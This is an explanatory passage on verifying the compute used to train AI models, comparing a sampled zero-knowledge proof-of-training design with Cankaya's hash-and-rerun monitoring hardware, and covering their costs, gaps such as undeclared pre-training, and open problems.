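Random checks can catch false results without covering every entry. If at least 1% of a set of results are false, checking 4,605 random entries has at most about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing them all. But a low total for the declared run doesn't rule out extra compute elsewhere. The researchers list proof of where the initial weights came from as a later upgrade. Without it, a developer could do part of the training beforehand and present the resulting weights as newly initialized. The compute used to generate private training data would also need separate evidence.

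Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. Baker and colleagues had cited an overhead of around 500,000 times for zero-knowledge proofs of training. The new design avoids most of that overhead by proving only samples and by using ordinary chips for the calculations that the proof checks.

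The low estimate calls for caution. Most of it is the overhead of making the chips produce exactly the same result every time, a figure the researchers take from tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Large runs often also split individual calculations between chips, and current methods of making that exactly repeatable reduce communication speed by 64–89%. The estimate excludes this slowdown, pending better software.

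The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each parameter, was done correctly for a model with at least a million parameters. They say nobody has done this. They presumably mean in the arithmetic that chips use, since they also cite earlier proofs for larger models in a simplified arithmetic. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it would not work for DeepSeek-V3 or Beam.

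Cankaya proposes re-running samples of the work. Devices on the network would record hashes of everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers, while the developer kept the underlying data. A verifier could later pick some hashes at random. The developer would feed the matching data into isolated computers inside the data centre. These computers would repeat the work and release only a result in an agreed format. If the data were missing or didn't match the hash, the developer would fail the check outright. If the repeated work gave a different output, the verifier would have to investigate, because a technical fault could be the cause.

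The system is meant for agreements between rival states and requires guards, sensors and physical inspections. That would be a heavy burden for a company whose only problem is an unexplained gap in its cloud records. Cankaya also doubts that knowing a model's total training FLOP is enough to police such an agreement, and so wants evidence about each piece of work.

For political and commercial reasons, Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The system could in principle use existing components, and Cankaya aims for it to be installed within weeks or months. But the design is still a draft, and Cankaya asks other experts to find its flaws. Like the zero-knowledge system, it would have to be in place before training began, so neither can settle a dispute about a run that has already finished.
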